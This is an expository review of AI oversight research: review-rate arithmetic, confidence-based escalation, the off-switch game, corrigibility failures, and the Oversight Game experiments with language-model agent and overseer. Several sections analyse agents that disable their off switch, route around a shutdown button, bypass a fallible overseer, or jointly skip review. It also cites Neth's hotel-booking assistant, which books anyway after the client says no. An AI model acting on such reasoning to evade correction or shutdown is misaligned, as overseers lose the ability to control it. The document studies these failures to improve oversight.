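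Full review in this example gives 84.25% accuracy, so no review rate can reach a target of 85%. In general, no rate suffices when p is greater than a + (1 − a)c. In that case, Azevedo advises against delegating the task as it stands and recommends finding a better agent, improving the correction, or splitting the task into parts that the system can handle. The required rate is also sensitive to the catch rate. If the reviewer caught 60% of errors instead of 65%, she would have to examine 93% of outputs to reach the 80% target, and if she caught less than about 56%, she could not reach it.

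The rule leaves out false blocks. If the reviewer also spoils a share f of the correct outputs she examines, each review adds (1 − a)c − af to the expected accuracy instead of (1 − a)c. With a false-block rate of 10%, full review in Azevedo's example reaches only 78.75%, so the 80% target can't be met. The rule also treats every caught error as repaired. A reviewer who stops a wrong action prevents the harm, but someone still has to do the task.

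### Masking

Review can hide how often an agent makes mistakes. Azevedo calls this masking and measures it by dividing the accuracy after correction by the accuracy before. In the paper's example, an agent has a raw accuracy of 66.7% and a reviewer catches 70% of all its errors, which raises the accuracy to 90% and gives a ratio of 1.35. A manager who sees only the 90% may conclude that the agent no longer needs review, but if the reviews stop, a third of the outputs will be wrong.

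Part of the 1.35 comes from how Azevedo scores the agent. The agent's true skill in the example is 80%, but old evidence expires and the formula counts expired evidence as no support. Measured against the true skill, the ratio would be about 1.18, so the error is in the same direction either way. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that granted autonomy based on corrected results granted 36% too much.

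Azevedo therefore recommends logging results before and after correction, and basing trust on the uncorrected ones. These are harder to obtain because someone has to judge outputs that nobody has corrected. Reviewing a random sample helps estimate how many are wrong. If the reviewer finds 27 errors in 100 randomly chosen outputs and her catch rate is 60%, about 45 of the 100 were wrong. This estimate depends on an accurate catch rate. For tests of reviewers on past cases, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends first establishing the right answer with ample time, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

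### How long quality lasts

A system that meets its target today may miss it later, as the tasks change and the agent's training goes out of date. Azevedo calls the expected time until this happens the autonomy time:

T = (Q − p − λH(W)) / μ

Q is the highest accuracy the system can sustain and p is the target. H(W) is the entropy of the workflow, which measures in bits how unpredictably the agent chooses routes, tools and timing, and λ is the accuracy lost per bit. The numerator is the margin above the target, and μ is the rate at which accuracy drifts down. For a reconstructed software-delivery workflow, Azevedo estimates Q = 0.86, p = 0.75, H(W) = 2.3 bits and λ = 0.02, which leaves a margin of 0.064. At μ = 0.012 per unit of time, the margin lasts about 5.3 units.

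The formula assumes a constant downward drift with random fluctuations. Under that assumption, the fluctuations do not change the average time, T, but they spread out the individual times so that more than half of systems fall below the target before T. A check scheduled for T would therefore usually come too late. The penalty for complexity is a local approximation, and the model does not account for sudden changes, such as a new version of the agent. In Azevedo's simulations, the autonomy time varied with 1/μ as predicted, but the formula overestimated it by about 20%. Because the simulator shares the theory's assumptions, this agreement provides little evidence about real systems.

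### Choosing which actions a person sees

A reviewer who picks actions at random examines mostly harmless ones, which make up 228 of the 240 examined in the running case. If a risk score placed 40 of the day's 50 harmful actions among those 240, the same reviewer would stop 32 harmful actions instead of 9.6.

The agent's own confidence can serve as the score. Suppose the agent is right with probability s, an error causes a loss of W, and a review causes a loss of L. Acting without review has an expected loss of (1 − s)W, so the agent should ask for review whenever s is below 1 − L/W. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold is best if the agent's estimate of s is accurate. If W is five times L, the agent should ask below 80% confidence, and if W is fifty times L, it should ask below 98%.

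Language models do not follow this rule by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models an accuracy figure for each decision and measured the accuracy at which they switched from mostly asking to mostly acting. GPT-5-mini switched at 53%, and four other models switched above 90%. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, one small model followed the rule almost perfectly, even on a type of decision absent from its training. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the trained model's share of correct choices fell to about 84%, so an agent that has learned the calculation still needs a good estimate of its own accuracy.

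A case that is hard for the agent may also be hard for the reviewer. Older methods, which go back to Chow's work on classifiers that may decline to answer, charge a fixed price for each case passed on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed price with the person's own expected loss on that case, and called the result learning to defer. The system minimises

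Σ [(1 − d) × loss of the model + d × loss of the person]

where d is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it decides. If the person is equally reliable on every case, this reduces to the older method. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma without pigment, which a model may recognise badly and a doctor even worse, so the model should decide despite its doubt. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) extends the method to reviewers who tire, by letting the person's accuracy depend on how many cases she has already handled.

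When the number of reviews is fixed, only the order of the agent's confidence scores matters, so an agent that overstates its confidence by the same amount on every case still sends the same cases to a person. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) treats agents' stated confidence as useful for ranking cases but not as a probability. But the ranking can also be poor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three coding models to judge finished solutions to 100 software tasks. The models predicted success rates of 61% to 77%, while the true rates were 22% to 35%. Given one success and one failure, they rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so sending the least confident cases to a person would have been barely better than sending random ones.

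### READY: measuring the review an agent needs

Researchers at Scale AI tested selective review on newer models. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, gave 16 agent systems 750 audits of patient records. One audit asked, for example, whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system returned a verdict and a stated confidence. A threshold then decided which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

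R = (1 − r) × accuracy of accepted verdicts + r × success rate of reviewers

No clinicians took part in the experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they receive. They chose each system's threshold on half of the audits, aiming for reliability five points above the target, and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if a 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability reached the target.

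On the half of the audits used to choose thresholds, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the confidence signal. Sonnet 5 gave a correct verdict higher confidence than an incorrect one 68% of the time, against 60% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to this ability, so a benchmark score does not show how much review an agent needs.

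Both review rates were higher than needed to reach 76% reliability, because of the safety margin and because each system used only a few confidence values. The estimated reliabilities were 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5. The systems also differed more in unaided accuracy on the test half, where the results for each type of verdict imply about 69% for GPT-5.4 and 75% for Sonnet 5. At Sonnet 5's review rate, random review would have given a reliability of about 80%, so choosing cases by confidence added about six percentage points.

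The gap between the two systems depends heavily on the reviewers' assumed success rate. With reviewers who succeed 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 would need 68.8% of cases reviewed and Sonnet 5 would need 41.6%. With perfect reviewers, the figures would be 27.2% and 25.6%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally successful on all cases, although a selective policy sends them the harder ones.

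The gain from targeting has been smaller elsewhere. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a method that learns which tasks most need human labels. The method matched the accuracy of spreading labels evenly across tasks with up to 22.7% fewer labels in synthetic tests, but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 tasks.

### Learning from the cases a person sees

Selective review also limits what an organisation can learn about its agent. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that starts without knowing how accurate the agent is at each level of confidence, and learns this only from the cases it sends to experts. If a few lucky early results make one level look reliable, the system stops sending cases at that level and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

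Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far allows, so it keeps sending poorly understood cases to experts until enough results come in. It also accounts for delay by using the threshold 1 − L/W with an L that includes the extra time later cases wait when one more is sent to an expert. The decision to ask therefore depends on the length of the queue.

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right and that the agent's accuracy at each level stays constant. If accuracy drifts, a class of actions that the system has learned to accept can become unsafe without anyone noticing. Reviewing a small random sample of actions guards against this. If the reviewer in the running case set aside 40 of her 240 daily reviews for randomly chosen actions, she would find about 8 harmful actions in a five-day week, and about 16 if the agent's rate of harm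 doubled.

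## The off-switch game: why an uncertain agent would accept review

Selective review works only if the agent sends people the cases it is supposed to send. An agent with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to withhold them, because people might switch it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. One early approach adjusted the agent's goal so that it would lose nothing by being switched off. At best, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this makes the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In the cooperative view, the agent's goal is instead to satisfy a person's preferences, and the agent is uncertain what they are.

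### Learning what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's preferences from their behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a common-payoff game between a person and an agent. In each round, both see the state of the world and both act. Their shared reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the agent starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. The agent therefore gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching it, although neither is written into the rules.

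Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In the cooperative game, she can often do better. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she ignored the agent, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. An agent that started with no idea of her preferences would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the agent infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

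### The game and the value of deference

In the off-switch game, an agent decides whether to accept review of a single action. The action is worth U to the overseer, where U may be negative. The overseer knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it, called its belief. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the overseer, who allows the action if U is positive and switches the agent off if U is negative.

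| Agent's move | Payoff if U is positive | Payoff if U is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers | U | 0 |

Deferring always yields the better of the other two payoffs, max(U, 0). Without the option to defer, the agent would have to choose between acting and switching off on the basis of the average, E[U]. The value of deference is the difference:

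V = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

V is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

Let G = E[max(U, 0)] be the expected benefit from cases where the action is good, and D = E[max(−U, 0)] the expected damage from cases where it is bad. Then E[U] = G − D, and V is the smaller of G and D. If the agent would otherwise act, deferring is worth D, the damage the overseer prevents; if it would otherwise switch itself off, deferring is worth G, the benefit she preserves. Deferring is therefore strictly better than either alternative whenever the agent assigns positive probability to both U > 0 and U < 0.

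The result requires her decision to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would yield some fraction of E[U], which is never better than the best the agent could do alone.

Suppose the agent's belief is a normal distribution with mean 1, so that without an overseer it would act and expect a payoff of 1. The standard deviation measures how uncertain it is:

| Standard deviation | Chance that U is negative | Payoff from deferring | Value of deference |
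|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.396 | 0.396 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 1.004 | 0.004 |

Both agents expect the same payoff from acting, but the uncertain one has about a hundred times as much to gain from asking. An agent certain that U is 1 gains nothing from asking, so even a tiny penalty for asking would lead it to act instead. The game has no such penalty, is played once, and gives the overseer full knowledge of U. Repeated and partially observable versions relax these assumptions.

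A designer cannot make an agent safe simply by adding uncertainty. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about what people wanted. Extra uncertainty gave agents more incentive to defer but made them less useful, especially when they had more actions to choose from.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields (1 − e)G − eD. Acting yields G − D, so for an agent that would otherwise act, deferring is better only if

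e < D / (G + D)

For the agent with a standard deviation of 2, this limit is 0.396/1.792, or about 22%. For the one with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 0.4%, so the more confident agent will bypass an overseer who is right 99% of the time. Sometimes an agent should bypass its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

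An agent with no uncertainty defers only to an overseer who never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that an agent that estimates a person's preferences from what she communicates may disable its off switch if her rationality is limited and the agent is certain of its estimates.

A constant error rate may be too pessimistic, since people make fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake. The original paper uses an overseer who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures how erratic she is. She is close to tossing a coin when U is near zero, and rarely wrong when it is far from zero. For normal beliefs with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the agent defers exactly when

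|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the agent defers as long as β is at most 2. At that limit, the overseer errs about 31% of the time on average, compared with 22% when her errors do not depend on the stakes. The agent tolerates more mistakes because most of them involve actions with low stakes.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that normal beliefs and this error pattern are often unnatural assumptions, and solved the game for any belief and any pattern of errors. The agent's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the overseer decides correctly in each case. If c is her catch rate and f her false-block rate, deferring is better than acting when

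cD > fG

The left side is the damage she prevents, and the right side is the benefit she blocks. Deferring is better than switching off when (1 − f)G > (1 − c)D. (The theorem as printed has a wrong subscript in the term for missed harm, but its proof has the right one.)

This version applies to the running case, where c is 0.8 and f is 0.1. Let a harmless action be worth 1 and a harmful one be worth −X, and suppose the agent knows only that 5% of its actions are harmful. If X is below about 2.4, the agent acts without asking, because the reviewer would block more benefit than harm. If X is between 2.4 and about 85, it defers. Above 85, it switches itself off, because the fifth of harmful actions she would miss would outweigh the benefit of the harmless actions she would allow. Both of Turan's losses for a missed harmful action, 5 and 50, are in the range where the agent defers. So a reviewer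 does not have to be very accurate for an agent to accept review, provided that the agent's estimates of these numbers are right.

### When obedience costs value

If the agent learns from each correction, it should need fewer of them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how this learning affects deference. In their model, a person repeatedly gives orders, and the agent may carry out each order or do something else. One kind of agent always obeys. Another uses all the orders so far to estimate the person's preferences, then takes the best action under that estimate.

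When a person sometimes gives bad orders, the best agent that estimates what she wants gets more reward than one that always obeys. As its estimate improves, the agent comes closer to following only the orders that are right. The more erratic the person is, the more the agent can gain from disobeying her in the long run, but the longer it takes to learn from her orders.

This argument for disobedience holds only if the agent has the right model of what people care about. In simulations with ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues gave some agents too few features and others too many. Agents with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Agents with extra features obeyed more than necessary but still got the full benefit of their autonomy. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards richer models and more obedience.

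They also propose a test in which the agent obeys for an initial period, then checks how often its own method would have led it to follow a person's first order. A method that simply picks the preferences that best explain the orders should nearly always follow the first one. If it doesn't, the agent's model probably lacks something, and the agent should keep obeying.

A more radical objection is that the agent may not need the off switch to learn. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent unsure of its true target would do better to learn the target by observing people than to let them shut it down. Once it had learned everything it could, it would have no reason to defer. The original paper acknowledges this limitation of the off-switch game, in which the overseer's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. With other sources, an agent might disable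 the switch, gather the information, and then decide.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this between Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that continuing to observe is also an action, so the agent has a reason to ask permission for it unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. He added that an agent could become certain of badly wrong preferences only if its initial belief had ruled out the right ones. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also argued that the agent can foresee that point and protect itself in advance.

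In the formula for V, the value of deference shrinks with D, and D shrinks as the agent learns. This is harmless if the agent's model is right, because the actions it takes without asking are good, but if the model is wrong, the agent may calculate a D of zero for an action that does great damage.

### An agent with the wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs such a case. A person's preferences depend on a parameter that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action is worth 2 to her if the parameter is 0 and −50 if it is 1, while a safe alternative is worth 1. The agent is uncertain about the parameter, as the theory recommends. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the agent to calculate +54 instead of the true value of −50.

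The faulty agent takes the dangerous course whatever it believes about the parameter and whatever the person tells it. The resulting loss of 50 in 5% of cases subtracts 2.5 from the expected payoff. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person expects to lose overall. Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty agent ignores the instruction to shut down. Its uncertainty does not help either, because the error is in a part of the model it treats as known.

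Carey then hard-codes the agent to obey the shutdown instruction. The person can now order the safe course and shut down any agent that disobeys, for an expected payoff of 0.9. This works until the agent finds a route that avoids the states in which she can press the shutdown button. Rewarding the agent for shutting down also fails, because an agent without the fault then shuts down too. Another remedy is to give the agent the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. Under this rule, even a small gain or loss in reward from avoiding the button determines whether the agent avoids it.

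The test proposed by Milli and colleagues would not catch every fault either. An agent that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one, may predict the person's orders perfectly and still do harm. Carey recommends a small module with verified code that can override the rest of the system, together with an agent that has no incentive to remove it. An approval gate that runs outside the agent is similar to this module, but it does not ensure that the agent has no incentive to remove it.

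Even an agent without a programming fault such as a sign error can go wrong because of its initial belief. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that may book a hotel for a client and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Here G is 40.5 and D is 0.5, so the assistant stops deferring once it puts the chance of a misleading answer above about 1.2%. Neth points out that it would still be willing to hear her answer if it could then decide for itself. At an error rate of 2%, however, booking has an expected value of about 2.8 even after she says no, so the assistant would listen and book anyway.

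One reply is that an agent should not always follow unreliable signals. Neth accepts this for an agent with a reasonable initial belief, but the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. If overseers can err, designers must instead specify the agent's initial belief correctly, which may be just as hard. Neth's numbers are a counterexample to any guarantee that uncertainty alone will make an agent defer, though they do not measure how often real agents would refuse.

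Neth also questions whether agents will value information. The theorem that free information never hurts in expectation applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and designers may want agents that give extra weight to the worst case. Such agents sometimes do better by avoiding information.

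Whether a person can correct an agent also depends on how the agent interprets her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one step, the first shape requires the next block to go at the side, while the second allows it to go at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person is simply building treats a block at the side as twice as likely under the first shape as under the second. If the robot started with more than two-thirds of its belief on the second shape, it will still favor that shape after seeing her place a block at the side. If she wants the first shape, nothing she can do in that step will prevent the robot from building the second.

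A robot that reads her move as deliberate teaching can avoid the mistake. If she wanted the second shape, she would have put the block on top, since that rules out the first. She put it at the side, so she must want the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reading identifies the goal in a single step for one class of games, limited to those in which each goal can have its own distinguishing action. Other researchers have worried that the method relies too much on people intending to teach.

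### Several agents under one overseer

Even if every agent would defer on its own, a group of them may not. Agrawal and colleagues give two agents the same three moves as before and let them choose simultaneously. If both defer, the overseer can allow both actions, either one, or neither. They call the group corrigible if deferring by everyone is an equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by deferring as by any other move. (They consider only equilibria without random choices.)

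In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The manager who oversees them has a β of 1, so an agent on its own defers if its expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5. Both agents meet this condition. Their expected payoffs, leaving out the option of scrapping a campaign because it is never the best reply, are as follows, with the first agent's payoff first:

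| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 defers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 defers | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The first agent does better by acting, whatever the second does. Given that, the second also does better by acting, so the only equilibrium is for both to bypass the manager. Both agents want the firm to profit, but they disagree about which campaign will be profitable. If an agent defers, the manager could run the other campaign alone, which that agent expects to lose money. The agent prevents this by acting.

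This result depends on the overseer making mistakes. If the overseer always picks the best available combination of actions, deferring is never worse than acting, whatever the other agent does and however the actions interact. If the overseer makes mistakes, whether deferring is still best depends on how the values of the actions combine. When the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, the other agent's contribution is the same whether the first agent acts, defers or switches off, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Agents that would defer alone then also defer as a group, however many there are.

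When the value of two agents' actions together differs from the sum of their separate values, the single-agent condition applies to each action's marginal contribution, which is what it adds to the other agent's action. For the first campaign, this is 0.4 times its own value minus 0.4 times the value of the other. It has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The agent would defer to the manager only if the mean were at most 0.16, so it does not defer. A much smaller interaction can also stop an agent from deferring. If an agent expects 0.4 from its own action and running both actions together adds a bonus of 0.15, its expected marginal contribution is 0.55, just above the limit of 0.5.

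Agrawal and colleagues found such failures with several other ways of combining values, including taking the larger or the smaller of the two. Their agents cannot communicate or observe each other's moves, and either ability could make the problem better or worse. As one remedy, they suggest designing systems so that the effects of different agents' actions roughly add up, as they do when two agents edit unrelated files rather than the same file.

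## Repeated oversight when every question has a cost

In the off-switch game, the agent decides once and asking has no cost. An agent that works all day may ask hundreds of times, and each question takes some of a person's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which users who have to approve every command gradually stop looking closely at what they approve. Overman and Bayati share this concern in their Oversight Game, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They assign a cost to every question and study when the agent and the overseer learn that a question is worth that cost.

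### The game

The Oversight Game is a Markov game, which means that the next state depends only on the current one and on what the players do there. In each state, the frozen agent proposes an action. As described in the first section, the agent then chooses whether to play or ask, while the overseer chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the overseer oversees, she can substitute another action or shut the system down permanently. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

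Each player's value is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

This model reduces to the off-switch game when there is a single decision, questions are free, and the overseer always responds by allowing the action or shutting the system down. Unlike in the off-switch game, the agent doesn't have to be uncertain about what the person wants to have a reason to ask, because it learns from repeated play that asking in some states leads to a higher reward.

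### Markov potential games

Overman and Bayati prove their main theorem for Markov potential games. In such a game, one function, called the potential, captures every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes policy and the others keep theirs, that player's value changes by exactly as much as the potential does. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, show that each player's value then splits into two parts:

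V_i = Φ + U_i

Φ is the potential, which is the same for all players, and U_i is a remainder that depends only on what the other players do. If all players receive the same reward, the potential is their common value and the remainders are zero.

A game can fail this test even if every state passes it separately. In one example from Leonardos and colleagues, player A receives 2 per step in the first state and player B receives 2 per step in the second, whatever they do. The players therefore have no conflict within either state. But their choices determine which state comes next, and each player wants to be in the state where it receives the reward, so their interests conflict in the game as a whole.

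These games are attractive for oversight because simple learning brings the players close to an equilibrium. Each player only has to keep adjusting its own policy in whatever direction raises its own value. The proof does not show that they find the best equilibrium.

### When more autonomy cannot hurt the overseer

The local alignment theorem applies when the agent switches from asking to playing in any one state and everything else stays the same. If the switch does not lower the agent's value, it does not lower the overseer's value either. The theorem requires both the potential structure and what Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, which is that the overseer's remainder, U_H, does not fall when the agent stops asking. This assumption excludes an overseer who benefits from the questions themselves.

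The proof is short. The agent's remainder does not depend on its own policy, so the potential rises by exactly what the agent gains. The overseer's value changes by the change in the potential plus the change in her remainder:

ΔV_H = ΔV_A + ΔU_H

Neither term on the right is negative, so the overseer's value does not fall. But the ask-burden assumption is strong. By the same equation, ΔU_H equals ΔV_H − ΔV_A, so the assumption requires the overseer to gain at least as much from the switch as the agent does, which almost assumes the result.

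When the agent and the overseer have identical rewards, the theorem is close to true by definition. They have the same value, so any change that raises the agent's value also raises the overseer's. Overman and Bayati call the guarantee straightforward in this case. The theorem is more interesting if it also covers players whose rewards differ.

They offer a strict-shutdown protocol as such a case. The overseer's only correction is to shut the system down, which is worth 0 to both players. Only she bears the cost of a question, and she values the proposed action at least as much as the agent does. Overman and Bayati show that the ask-burden assumption then holds, but their proof takes the potential structure for granted. A one-step version shows how much that requires. Let the action be worth A to the agent and B to the overseer, and let a question cost her c. The agent's payoff comes first:

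| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | A, B | A, B |
| Agent asks | A, B − c | 0, −c |

Suppose the players move through the four cells and back to the start, changing one choice at a time. In a potential game, the movers' gains must add up to zero, because the potential returns to its starting value. Here the agent first switches from playing to asking and gains 0. The overseer then switches from trusting to overseeing and gains −B, the agent switches back to playing and gains A, and the overseer switches back to trusting and gains 0. The total is A − B, which is zero only if both players value the action equally.

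So the protocol extends the theorem to the case where only the overseer bears the cost of the questions but not, at least in this one-step form, to the case where she and the agent disagree about whether the action is good. The condition that she values the action at least as much as the agent does would in any case exclude the most worrying disagreement, where the agent wants to do something she considers harmful.

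A different result covers rewards that differ slightly, and it needs neither the potential structure nor the ask-burden assumption. Suppose each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part that is never larger than κ in either direction. *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) analyses such perturbed team games as near relatives of potential games. Each player's value is then within κ/(1 − γ) of the shared value. Comparing the overseer's gain with the agent's involves four such gaps, one for each player before the switch and one for each after it. A switch that helps the agent can therefore cost the overseer at most

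4κ/(1 − γ)

Small per-step differences add up quickly here. In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, so the bound is 200, while the largest loss from a single event in that environment is 50. The bound would fall below 50 only if κ were less than 0.125.

### The safe policy with the least oversight

Overman and Bayati get further by assuming identical rewards and choosing their terms. Both players lose λ whenever the system executes an unsafe action, c_ask whenever the agent asks, and c_over whenever the overseer oversees. A designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in each state, but doesn't need to know the agent's original goal.

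If a pair of policies has the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing among all pairs that never lead to an unsafe action, neither player can reduce that cost by changing policy alone without making the pair unsafe. This theorem follows almost immediately from how the pair is chosen, so it mainly describes a target for designers. It also assumes that a safe pair exists. There may be none if the overseer misses a fifth of the harmful actions put to her, as the reviewer in the running case does.

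The same reward also allows the bad equilibrium from the first section's two-by-two game, where the agent never asks and the overseer never oversees. A larger penalty for harm does not remove this equilibrium, because neither player can prevent the harm alone. Overman and Bayati derive a penalty above which the best pair of policies overall is safe, under a further condition on how rarely an unsafe pair can cause harm. But learning that reaches an equilibrium may not reach this best pair.

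Whether this is a practical problem depends on the payoffs and on where learning starts. If harm at a single dangerous step lowers the payoff by 50 and a question lowers it by 0.1, asking is worthwhile once the overseer oversees more than 0.2% of the time. When both learners start by choosing at random, the oversight rate is far above that threshold, but it is below the threshold if the overseer has already stopped responding.

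Corrections may also interfere with the agent's original task. Suppose each correction reduces performance on the task by at most ε if the agent returns to its old policy afterwards. The total loss is then at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99. This bound allows for a correction at every step, so the loss should be smaller if corrections are rare. A shutdown loses everything the agent would still have achieved, so the bound covers it only when there was little left to gain.

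### Lava in a gridworld

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt corridors, which carried a smaller penalty than the surrounding grass. Then they put lava in three places on its route and kept its policy fixed, so it would walk through all three.

The overseer was a second learned policy. It could recognise immediate danger but had no information about the route to the goal, so its corrections were random moves that avoided lava. The penalty was 50 for stepping into lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Each policy learned independently, using the shared reward.

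Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both players at first intervened at about half of the steps, and both rates settled at 28.2%. They sometimes intervened before the agent was next to the lava. On the route that Overman and Bayati show, the first correction comes at the third step, because moving onto the grass there opens a safe way round.

In a second version, asking cost only the agent (0.05) and overseeing cost only the overseer (0.5). The bound on the overseer's loss is 200 in this version, and the outcome was far better than that bound guarantees. Violations again fell to zero, with the agent asking at about 40% of steps and the overseer overseeing at about 32%. So at at least 8% of steps, the agent asked and the overseer did not oversee.

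An agent that asked about 28.2% of its actions would send the reviewer in the running case 282 questions a day, but she has time for only 240. The Oversight Game penalizes each question but doesn't limit their number. Its overseer's corrections also don't get worse as the number of questions grows, although that decline was the reason for the penalty.

### Two language models as agent and overseer

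The larger experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which an AI assistant receives vague instructions and has tools that can do damage. No human took part. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-30B played the agent and the overseer. Each learned through its own small set of added weights. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had turned each scenario into a map of about ten states, with two risky decisions on average.

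In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give everyone invited to a party access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. The assistant may misread the guest list, and the user has not said when access should end. If the assistant acts alone, the chance of harm is 80% when it decides who gets access and 75% when it decides when access ends, with a penalty of 40 each time. Completing the task earns 30, and asking and overseeing cost 3 each.

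Never asking gives an expected total of −32, and asking and overseeing at every step gives about −18. Intervening only at the two risky decisions is the best of the three. Overman and Bayati value it at about 21, but their figure counts only half the interaction costs and omits the 30% chance that the overseer halts the task at the first decision. Including both lowers the total to roughly 10 to 13.

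Training used 114 of the scenarios, and the other 30 served as a test. Averaged over ten training runs, the two models ended up intervening at these rates:

| | Agent asks | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky states | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe states | 3.9% | 2.7% |

In this environment, a question that the overseer acts on always leads to a safe step. The agent and overseer therefore left at most 0.8% of risky states unprotected on average. The rates varied more at safe states, where the agent in one run still asked 19.3% of the time.

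The prompts told the agent to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky and told the overseer to check in similar cases. Before training, both already did so at about 85% of risky states, but also at 40% to 50% of safe ones, so training did more to remove needless questions than to teach the models to notice danger. The scenarios also made danger easy to notice. For example, at the second risky decision in the smart-lock case, the description of the state mentions that the user gave no end time, an omission a deployed agent would have to notice itself.

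The two players also had the same underlying model and read nearly the same text, which makes it easier to agree on when to intervene. A human overseer would see different things and make mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. They kept testing and checking the work, but their checks could not have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they were good at finding a task's defects. In the Oversight Game, such a person would choose "oversee" at the right moment, but the harmful action could still go ahead. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work.

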